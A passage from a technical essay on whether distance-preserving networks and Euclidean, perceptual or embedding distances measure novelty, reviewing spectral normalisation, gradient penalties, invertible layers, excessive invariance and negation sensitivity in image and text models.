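A network can also keep fine detail by converting it into a coarser signal. The stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) average zero, like a blank row, but ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 1, 0), which averages 0.5, so the feature still records that the area is striped after downsampling. But the network has to learn filters that do this for each kind of detail, and training on labels favours only filters that help separate the known classes.

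### Searching for collapsed pairs

Most pairs of natural photographs keep their low-frequency distances, but collapse could still occur elsewhere, so the researchers searched for it directly. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly chose a random direction, removed the part that would change the distance from the original features, and took a small step along what remained. They stopped when the image had moved about 4.47 units.

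In an ordinary network, the features moved 0.67 units. With spectral normalisation at a limit of 0.9, they moved 0.89 units, a third further. Limits of 3 and 6 gave 0.75 and 0.71, and a limit of 9 gave 0.62, less than in the ordinary network. Spectral normalisation made collapse somewhat harder to find when the limit was strict. Part of the difference might come from the overall scale of the features, which can vary between networks.

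The search also contradicted the frequency theory, which predicts that low-frequency changes to the image move the features more than high-frequency changes do. When the researchers allowed only low-frequency changes, the features of the network with a limit of 0.9 moved 0.63 units, compared with 0.90 for high-frequency changes. They could restore the predicted order by removing high frequencies from the feature maps after every block, which forces the theorem's condition to hold. The search then found no low-frequency change that left the features nearly unchanged, but *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* describes the loss of accuracy as large.

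The same paper reports how well the networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect unfamiliar images. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs come from the same kind of source as CIFAR-10's and differ mainly in their classes.

| Limit on α | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
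| 9 | 95.6% | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| None | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

The ordinary network has the highest average AUROC in both tests. For house numbers, the results vary too much between runs to support a ranking. For CIFAR-100, the strictest limit scores 0.033 lower than no limit, a gap several times the reported error. The strictest limit is the only setting in the table with a positive lower bound for each block, and it has the lowest accuracy and the worst detection of new classes. On pictures of clothing, the strictest limit has a slightly higher AUROC for detecting digits, 0.988 compared with 0.983, but its accuracy is 1.5 percentage points lower.

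### Gradient penalties

van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise the gradient of their classifier's summed similarities to the class centres. Let q be the squared length of this gradient. A large q means that a tiny change in the input can change the sum a great deal. They compare two penalties:

two-sided: λ(q − 1)²
one-sided: λ · max(0, q − 1),

where λ sets the strength. If q is 3, the two-sided penalty is 4λ and the one-sided penalty 2λ. If the output is completely flat, q is 0, and the two-sided penalty is λ while the one-sided penalty is 0. The one-sided version thus limits sensitivity but accepts total collapse.

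They compared the penalties on the "two moons" dataset, where two classes of points form interlocking crescents in a plane. Without a penalty, the classifier was certain about regions far from the data. The one-sided penalty did not fix this, but with the two-sided penalty, the classifier was certain only around the crescents.

At each point, a single gradient covers one of the two directions in a plane, but only one of 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalising the gradients of the whole feature vector, which is closer to what the theory requires. This worked on the crescents but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets. The exact penalty takes a lot of computation, so they estimated it with random projections, and they attribute the unsatisfactory results to noise in these estimates. Their experiment therefore does not show whether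 an exact penalty on all the features would work on larger datasets.

Part of the penalty's benefit comes from countering the classifier's own loss, which encourages collapse by pulling the features of each class towards a single centre. In a test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the penalty raised the centre-based classifier's AUROC by 0.066, but an ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, only 0.021 below the centre-based classifier with the penalty.

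### Why an invertible network can still lose distances

An invertible feature extractor cannot give two different inputs exactly the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested one in an appendix and found that it worked well on the two crescents, but on larger data they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty. Invertible networks also use a lot of memory because they keep as many values as they receive. The researchers infer that reducing the dimension is an important part of why the other networks work.

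Invertibility would not have guaranteed distance awareness anyway. A common type of invertible layer splits the input into two parts and outputs

(x₁, x₂ + t(x₁)),

where t is any learned function. Subtracting t(x₁) from the second part recovers the input, however wild t is. Suppose t(x₁) = 1000x₁. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, −1000) are about 1,000 units apart, but their features, (0, 0) and (1, 0), are only 1 unit apart. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 unit apart, and their features are about 1,000 units apart. The layer loses no information and reverses the order of the two distances.

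Some invertible maps have no positive lower bound on the ratio of output distance to input distance. The function h(x) = x/(1 + |x|) is invertible on the whole line, but it maps 10 to 0.909 and 1,000 to 0.999, so a distance of 990 becomes 0.09. The compression grows without limit further out. A detector could in principle undo it, but one that uses Euclidean distances between features will treat 1,000 as a close neighbour of 10.

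### Whether stronger regularisation improves detection

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with and without spectral normalisation, 25 times each, and scored each input by the density of its features. They used a Wide ResNet and VGG-16, an older design without residual connections.

| Training data and OOD data | Wide ResNet, without | Wide ResNet, with | VGG-16, without | VGG-16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
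| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

Spectral normalisation made almost no difference to VGG-16. This fits the theory, because a limit on r can produce a lower bound only if the block adds r(x) to an unchanged x. In the Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation improved four of the five results, one of them by 0.05, and did not lower accuracy. These gains conflict with the CIFAR-10 results in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, where the network without a limit did best. Both papers used a Wide ResNet of the same size and similar training schedules, but the second changed the downsampling and moved the normalisation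 layers. The effect of spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 is probably small if such details can reverse it.

Another result from Mukhoti and colleagues suggests that spectral normalisation does more than preserve distances. They also scored inputs by the entropy of the softmax class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. For the network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of this score from 0.774 to 0.854. The AUROC of the density score, which measures how far the features lie from the training data, stayed at 0.875.

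If preserving distances were what improved uncertainty estimates, preserving them more strictly should improve the estimates further, at least up to a point. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation. It then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones. For van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, a stronger gradient penalty went with worse results, with a correlation of −0.83. For the two methods based on spectral normalisation, the correlations had opposite signs, 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for Mukhoti and colleagues' method, so tightening the limit that spectral normalisation sets went with better results in one and worse results in the other.

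Training the network to reconstruct the input from its features gave the clearest benefit, although this method does not preserve distances. Stronger reconstruction training gave better results, with a correlation of 0.76. Postels and colleagues also found no strong relation between the strength of distance-preserving regularisation and out-of-distribution detection. They suggest that the distance-preserving methods preserve the wrong distance, because Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful.

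Another possible explanation for their result is that the networks did not preserve Euclidean distance. The hidden layers had 100 units for an image of 784 pixels, so no setting could have guaranteed a lower bound on feature distance relative to input distance over all inputs. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring how closely feature distances follow input distances at each strength.

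The usual way of choosing hyperparameters does not favour these regularisers either. When Postels and colleagues chose the weight of the gradient penalty by the loss on held-out training data, the best value was 0. Loss on familiar inputs does not reward features that would help detect unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the penalty weight λ with a third dataset, or by how well the uncertainty identified the classifier's mistakes.

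### Networks with exact bounds

Better designs can at least make the bounds reliable. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set both bounds for the whole network instead of for each layer. They start from a convex function F, one that curves upwards everywhere, whose curvature is at least 1/β. For each input x, the network finds the vector y that maximises ⟨x, y⟩ − F(y), where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This y can move by at most β for each unit that x moves. The features are

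h(x) = y + L1 · x,

which multiply every distance by at least L1 and at most L1 + β. In one dimension, F(y) = y² has a curvature of 2, so β is 0.5. Maximising xy − y² gives y = x/2, and with L1 = 0.5 the result is h(x) = x, which lies within the bounds of 0.5 and 1.

In one comparison of designs, networks were fitted to a function with a sudden jump. To fit the jump as closely as possible, a network must be as steep as its upper bound allows. With a bound of 50, a network with spectral normalisation reached 32.5 per cent of the bound, and the new design reached 99.9 per cent. A bound calculated by multiplying the limits of separate layers can therefore be much higher than the steepness a trained network reaches. The test gives no direct evidence about how closely trained networks approach the lower bound.

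To get exact bounds, the network must solve an optimisation problem for every input. A single unit can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes even a quarter-turn rotation of the plane. Stacking several units removes this restriction but makes the bounds looser again.

The detection results provide little evidence about the effect of the lower bound. On the two crescents, a network with a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 6 kept its certainty closer to the data than one trained with the gradient penalty. On pictures of clothing, replacing the gradient penalty with the new design raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 for detecting digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for detecting letters. But Kinoshita and Toyoizumi set the lower bound, L1, to 0 in this experiment, so it can't explain the improvement. The 0.862 baseline was also weak, since van Amersfoort and colleagues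 had reported 0.955 for clothing and digits with a convolutional network.

For CIFAR-10, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put a convolutional version of their network in front of van Amersfoort and colleagues' classifier. Accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent, and the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers rose from 0.83 to 0.89. The guarantee that distances are preserved covers only the first stage, so the ordinary network after it can still map two well-separated inputs to the same features.

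## Whether distance between images measures novelty

Preserving Euclidean distance between images helps a novelty detector only if unfamiliar images lie further from the training data than familiar ones do. Suppose a 32 by 32 checkerboard, whose pixels alternate between 0 and 1, is shifted by one pixel so that the pattern continues at the edge. Every pixel changes by 1, so the shifted image is √1,024 = 32 from the original, the largest possible distance between two images of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is only √(1,024 × 0.25) = 16 from the original. If the original is the only training example and novelty is measured by distance from it, the grey image counts as half as novel as the shifted checkerboard.

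A colour image of the same size has 3,072 values. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value moves the image a distance of about √(3,072 × 0.01) = 5.5. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours moves it only √(48 × 0.25) = 3.5. The noise makes the picture slightly grainy, but the patch could contain the only digit on a distant speed-limit sign.

Unlike noise, blurring looks like a large change but barely affects Euclidean distance, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Suppose a photograph of cloth has a fine texture that varies by 0.05 above and below the average colour. Blurring the texture away moves the image a distance of 2.8, half as far as brightening every value by 0.1.

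*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moved one photograph a distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry moved another 22. Random noise that moved the photographs just as far was imperceptible. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, noise that moves the image 19 changes each colour value by only about 0.05. The same problem arises in any collection of images with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

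### How distances concentrate

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance from a query to its nearest data point approaches the distance to its farthest one as the number of coordinates grows.

As the number of coordinates grows, distances between random points can become more similar relative to their average, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the d coordinates are independent, the average of the sum grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. For two points with standard Gaussian coordinates, the typical distance is √(2d), while the standard deviation of the distance stays at about 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the typical distance is 78, and about 95 per cent of pairs are between 76 and 80 apart. Beyer and colleagues give examples where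 distances also converge with correlated coordinates. In their simulations, the contrast between near and far points could fade with as few as 10 to 15 coordinates.

Because distances concentrate in high dimensions, a novelty detector based on distance can miss changes to a few coordinates but detect changes spread across all of them. Suppose familiar inputs have 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the score is the distance from their mean. Familiar inputs score about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. An input with one coordinate at 5, an extremely rare value, scores only about 0.2 higher on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59. If the standard deviation of every coordinate is 10 per cent larger, the score rises to about 61, and the detector catches almost every such input. In images, a small new object is similar to the first case, and sensor noise is similar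 to the second.

Distances do not concentrate when the data have few independent ways to vary. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points that each have the same value in every coordinate. These points lie on a diagonal line, so one number identifies each of them, however many coordinates it has. Well-separated clusters are another exception. A query inside one cluster is much closer to that cluster than to the others. The points within the cluster may still be almost equally far from the query, but a novelty detector needs only the contrast between clusters.

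*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes high-dimensional data in general as lying on or near a low-dimensional surface. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) cites this as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain accurate on high-dimensional data, where full concentration of distances would make their predictions random. The earlier estimate of about 35 dimensions for CIFAR-10 suggests how much this helps. For 35 independent Gaussian coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance is about 12 per cent of its typical value, compared with 1.3 per cent for 3,072 coordinates. This is much better contrast between distances, but 35 is still above the range in which Beyer and colleagues saw that contrast begin to fade.

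Neighbours can still be meaningful even when distances concentrate strongly. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) treat each data point as a true signal plus random noise and ask whether the noise changes which of two points is closer to a third. Suppose y is truly closer to x than z is, and let d be the number of coordinates. If the gap ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖² grows faster than √d, the probability that the noisy distances preserve this order approaches 1. If it grows more slowly, the probability approaches 1/2. The amount of noise affects how many coordinates it takes to approach these limits, but not which limit applies.

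Their formula can be applied to the colour image above. Suppose every image, in training and in use, carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two noisy copies of the same picture are typically 7.8 apart, and changing the patch in one of them raises this to 8.6. Although the noise contributes far more to the distance than the patch does, the unchanged copy is almost certain to be closer. If only one pixel changes, by 0.5, the probability that the unchanged copy is closer falls to about 65 per cent.

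The patch remains detectable because all the images carry the same kind of noise. If the training images are clean and a new camera adds the noise, a noisy copy of a picture is 5.5 from the clean original, while a clean copy with a new patch is only 3.5 away. High dimension alone therefore does not make Euclidean distance fail. Nuisance variation that appears in use but not in training is a bigger problem, because it raises the novelty score.

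### A distance that agrees with the labels

Tramèr and colleagues define what a suitable distance would have to do. Let O(x) be the label that people give to x. A distance is aligned with this labeller if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

for every input x, every x₁ with the same label as x and every x₂ with a different label. Euclidean distance fails this test if the patch changes the number on the sign, because the altered sign is 3.5 from the original and the noisy copy, whose label is the same, is 5.5 away.

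The definition matters for adversarial robustness, the attempt to make a classifier keep its prediction whenever an input moves by no more than some distance ε. With ε = 3, the guarantee does not cover the noisy copy, so the classifier might still be oversensitive and change its prediction because of harmless noise. With ε = 6, the classifier has to give the altered sign the same label as the original even though the right answer has changed, which is excessive invariance.

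The argument applies to any misaligned distance, which is one where, for some input x, an input with the same label lies at least as far away as one with a different label. The distance from x to the closest input with a different label is ε*. If ε is smaller than ε*, the guarantee does not cover that same-label input, though the classifier may still label it correctly. If ε is larger than ε*, the guarantee covers an input whose label should change, so the classifier is certain to be excessively invariant. The argument therefore limits what a distance-based guarantee can achieve but does not rule out a good classifier.

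A detector that relies on the distance itself is less flexible. If the clean photograph is its only training example, it gives the noisy copy a score of 5.5 and the altered sign a score of 3.5, so any threshold low enough to flag the altered sign also flags the noisy copy.

Tramèr and colleagues then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a classifier can give every new input the label of the closest example. That example always has the right class, so ten labelled digits would be enough to classify all digits perfectly. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

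For novelty detection, the labeller would also have to recognise classes absent from training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs does not do this. If it labels an aeroplane "dog", the distance built from it puts the aeroplane at 0 from every dog. The lemma concerns perfect alignment, though, and a distance that is right for most inputs could be much easier to build.

Novelty scores can be wrong even when distance is aligned. Suppose cats occupy positions 0 to 10 on a line, dogs 100 to 101, and foxes 106 to 107. Distance along the line is aligned, because every animal is closer to all members of its own class than to any other animal. But if the training examples are a cat at 0 and a dog at 101, and the score is the distance to the nearest training example, a new cat at 10 scores 10 and a fox at 106 scores only 5. The detector also needs an estimate of how widely each class spreads.

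### Digits that change while the prediction stays the same

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One published network provably classifies 87 per cent of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that many looked like other digits to people. The network's labels matched people's on 63 per cent of the images altered by an algorithm (the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent) and on 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

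The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that changes of up to 0.4 leave the right answer unchanged. People changed their answer for 37 per cent of the algorithm's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. Because the network was robust to changes of this size, it still gave the original label to 96 per cent of the algorithm's images.

More robust networks did worse on such images. Of the algorithm's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51 per cent, and five robust networks agreed on 8 to 27 per cent. On images altered in only about 26 pixels, the ordinary network agreed with people on 80 per cent and the robust networks on 27 to 58 per cent. When the researchers trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, the more robust networks agreed with people less often.

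Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and probably nothing like the altered ones. In such uniform data, features that have little to do with a digit's meaning can predict its label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but would be useless for digits written with a thick pen.

Tramèr and colleagues show the effect in a model where x₁ is either −0.5 or 0.5 and its sign determines the label. A second feature, x₂, is either −1 or 1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the cleaned dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate and withstands any change of up to 0.99 per coordinate, but changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true label without changing the prediction. Augmentation that randomises x₂ would remove this shortcut. On MNIST, training with rotated and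 shifted digits increased agreement with people, but networks trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Limiting how strongly a network responds to changes therefore does not make it respond to the right ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) relates this to the singular values of a linear map, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The largest singular value limits sensitivity, as L2 does in the bi-Lipschitz condition, and the smallest limits invariance, as L1 does. Neither value determines the other.

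The MNIST results concern predictions, and features may behave differently. In a study that Tramèr and colleagues cite, it was hard to find images of different classes that had nearly the same class scores before softmax in robust networks. Other studies found that such pairs were common in ordinary networks. Robust training could therefore help a novelty score based on these class scores, even where it makes the predicted label less responsive to meaningful changes.

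### Different pictures with identical outputs

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how much information about an image an ordinary classifier's outputs can leave out. The researchers built an invertible network for ImageNet whose final vector has as many values as the input. Only 1,000 of these values, one for each class, determine the prediction. They combined those 1,000 values from one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second, but the network gave it the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

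They could do this with almost any pair of images. The network performed about as well as a standard 18-layer residual network, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent compared with 30.4 per cent. A search on a standard 152-layer network also found very different images with nearly identical class scores, so invertibility was not the cause.

A novelty score computed from the 1,000 values alone cannot distinguish such pictures, but one that also used the remaining values could. The amount of invariance a detector inherits therefore depends on which of the network's values it uses.

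In another test, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 10. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. Any such move covers at least 9 units, so the Euclidean distance between the inputs would have revealed the change.

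They attribute excessive invariance partly to the usual classification loss, which does not push the network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough. To address this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused values and penalise the main network when that classifier succeeds, which pushes information about the label into the outputs. They prove that the outputs then keep this information when the data change, provided the unused values do not become more informative about the label. But the guarantee covers only the known labels, so it does not extend to features that matter only for new classes.

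### Learned perceptual metrics

Researchers have also tried to replace pixel distance with a distance learned from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS, which compares the features of two images at several layers of a trained network. In simplified notation, it is

d(x, x′) = Σ (average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y′)‖²),

summed over the layers. Here y and y′ are the two images' features at one position, scaled to length 1, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own weight in w. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from people's judgements.

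The judgements came from a test in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. On average, two people agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Euclidean distance matched people's choices 63.2 per cent of the time, and SSIM, a widely used measure based on local image structure, 63.1 per cent. Distances between the features of three networks trained to classify ImageNet matched 67.0 to 68.9 per cent before any fitting to human judgements, so the best network closed about half the gap between Euclidean distance and people.

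Training matters more here than the network's architecture. Networks trained without labels, for example to solve picture puzzles, did about as well as classifiers, while networks with random weights did little better than the pixel-based measures. A perceptual metric therefore depends on what its network has learned to represent.

LPIPS was designed for distortions of small patches. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to whole images that differ in pose, layout or number of objects. They fine-tuned large vision models on people's choices, and the resulting metric predicted 96.2 per cent of the choices on its test images. However, the dataset includes only comparisons on which all participants agreed, so the figure measures how well DreamSim reproduces clear judgements.

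Many comparisons have no single clear answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. People can switch between these senses of similarity, so their judgements may not form a metric. Suppose someone puts the red square and the red circle 1 unit apart because of their colour, the red circle and the blue circle 1 unit apart because of their shape, and the red square and the blue circle 5 units apart. The two distances through the red circle add up to 2, which is less than the direct distance of 5, so these judgements violate the triangle inequality that every metric must satisfy.

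Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, measured this problem by showing people three images and asking which differed most in a stated respect, such as lighting, pose or colour. They then trained a metric, TPIPS, that uses a text prompt to specify the respect in which to compare images. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the human answer.

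| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the prompt | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, given the prompt | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim select the same image whichever respect the question is about, so when the right answer depends on the respect, they must sometimes be wrong. TPIPS avoids this, but someone has to name the respect in advance. A person monitoring a factory camera can ask about cracks, but nobody can list every way a future image might be new. Wang and colleagues also found that TPIPS does not fully separate respects. When the question was about the number of objects, it rated an image of two ducks as more similar to another image of two ducks than to an image of two other things.

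Perceptual metrics also cannot detect differences that their networks' features have lost, and they give little weight to some that remain. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) reports that DreamSim penalises flaws in prominent objects more heavily than flaws that affect only the background. For a car's camera, a small obstacle far down the road may matter more than anything in the foreground. Better networks may not solve this. Fu and colleagues note that as features improve at vision tasks, the distances between them eventually stop matching human judgements of similarity.

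Human judgement is a limited standard for novelty. To most people, an X-ray with a hairline fracture looks almost the same as one without, so a metric that reproduced their judgements would assign a small distance between the two images. The tests above measure agreement with human judgements of similarity, not how well a metric detects inputs that a model cannot handle.

### Where Euclidean distance works

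Euclidean distance works well for a small number of measurements on suitable scales, because each coordinate then describes something relevant and none dominates merely because of its units. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation often gives suitable scales. If an engine's oil pressure is normally 4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2, a fall to 2 bar counts as 10 standard deviations, while a temperature 6 degrees above normal, with a standard deviation of 5, counts as 1.2. Choosing the scale still requires knowledge of the problem, as the objection from changes of coordinates showed. In the earlier comparison of detectors for tabular data, no learned features improved on distances to the nearest neighbours in the raw data.

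Pixel distance is also more meaningful when images are aligned. Tramèr and colleagues consider it meaningful for MNIST, although their algorithm for altering digits still rotated, shifted and resized training images before looking for the closest one. For the same reason, pixel distance could suit a fixed camera that photographs identical parts in the same position and light. Tangent distance allows for small transformations such as shifts, so it can compare images that are slightly misaligned.

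A distance score easily detects gross corruption that adds variation to an image, but it can miss corruption that removes variation. Suppose the values in colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two unrelated photographs are then typically √(3,072 × 2 × 0.0625) = 19.6 apart. Random static, in which each value is 0 or 1, is typically 31 from a photograph, so the score flags it. A plain grey frame from a camera with a covered lens is only about 13.9 from a photograph, so the score rates it as less novel than an ordinary photograph.

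## Whether distance between texts measures novelty

Subtracting one photograph from another gives a distance, though a poor one. This doesn't work for text, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a computer numbers only as labels. If "cat" is token 500 and "tax" is token 501, the difference of 1 doesn't measure how similar they are. Researchers therefore have to choose how to measure input distance for text. They can count the edits that turn one text into another, compare the vectors that a model stores for individual tokens (token embeddings), or compare the single vectors that a model computes for whole texts (sentence embeddings).

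### A sentence, its paraphrase and its negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, people rated this headline and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Inserting "not" after "may" negates the first headline.

The negation takes one edit. The paraphrase takes three, because two words change and "against" is new. Edit distance therefore puts the negation closer.

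Suppose each word's token embedding is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and a text's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The headline then has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to its negation and 0.67 to its paraphrase. Trained embeddings give related words similar vectors, which raises the paraphrase's similarity to the headline. But even if "boost" had the same vector as "help", and "study" the same as "DNA", the paraphrase would only match the negation's 0.94, because "against" changes the average as much as "not" does.

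Cao compared the sentence embeddings of nine models. The negation was closer in eight of them, and the ninth gave a tie.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Words edited | 3 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity, averaged word vectors | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity, gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity, bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity, multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

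This is a hard example. Cao also negated the sentences in a large collection of pairs that people had rated. For pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the embeddings put the two sentences closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77 per cent of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so in about half.

A sentence and its negation concern the same topic, so a small distance between them can be appropriate. Cao points out that topic search and contradiction detection need different trade-offs, and proposes giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, but only for tasks where negation matters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on sentences that differ in negation or in how strongly they hedge a claim.

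### Wording and meaning in one number

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word, and paraphrase it by replacing many. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows how this habit distorts tests of embeddings. Word overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. In Frias's naturally written examples, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and paraphrases about 0.06. The reversal moved the embedding less than the paraphrase in all 180 comparisons.

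When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal overlap, however, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of nine model configurations separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The tests had only ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that good embeddings record meaning as well as wording, and that a single distance mixes the two. The best cosine-similarity threshold for separating agreement from reversal differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, so no single threshold suited both.

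*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the overlap problem by comparing texts across languages. It makes a small edit that changes the meaning of an English sentence, then tests whether the original's translation is still closer to the original than to the edited version. Across more than 275 languages, the 14 embedding models tested handled added negations best. They did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general term. *Sentence Smith* (2025), whose editing method *ALEE* extends, uses "penguin" and "bird" to illustrate the last kind of edit, since most birds can fly but penguins can't.

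Accuracy was 15 to 16 per cent lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though the edit still changed only one sentence. A detector that embeds whole documents may therefore miss a single altered clause.

### Word order and deleted words

*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes that an average of token embeddings is exactly invariant to word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector, so their feature distance is zero, and no metric that separates the two sentences can give a positive lower bound on it.

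Models that compute each token's vector from its context do respond to word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that shuffling a text in blocks of eight words left its T5 embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the original, and shuffling every word lowered this to 0.73. BERT gave similar results. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compares embeddings from large language models using a score that equals 1 when two sets of embeddings arrange the same texts identically. Reversing or shuffling the words gave scores of 0.67 to 0.71, while changing only the prompt gave scores above 0.90. But a shuffled sentence is usually gibberish, so these results show sensitivity to disorder. Michail and colleagues' role swaps are a better test of whether a model distinguishes who did what to whom.

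Deleted words can be equally hard to detect. In two small collections of instructions, Frias found that one embedding model separated instructions with a missing constraint from faithful rewrites no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.47. For instructions that weakened "must" to "should", the AUROCs were 0.00 and 0.13, so the weakened versions were nearly always closer to the original than faithful rewrites were. High word overlap probably explains much of this.

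### Language models that keep the old answer

Language models' answers also show excessive invariance. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40 per cent. The questions are unnatural, which may account for some of the errors.

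The features change even when the answer stays the same. In one open model, Gemma 3-12B, negation reduced one component's attention to the words identifying the answer, such as "Spain". Attention fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model changed its answer, and from 38 to 17 per cent when it repeated the old one. In the failures, the component still responded to "not", but too weakly to change the output. A distance score computed from those features could therefore register a change that is not visible in the answer.

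Models also make the opposite error. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording questions without changing their meaning lowered the accuracy of two models by 0.06 to 0.10. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues altered 25 well-known puzzles so that the right answer changed. Leading models of the time solved the originals almost perfectly but often gave the stock solution to the altered versions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that people and models make similar mistakes when changing one word changes the right answer.

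### Reducing one error can increase the other

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both errors in BERT when it judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They replaced words with synonyms and counted how often they could change a correct prediction. They also replaced one word with its opposite and counted how often the prediction stayed the same when it should have changed.

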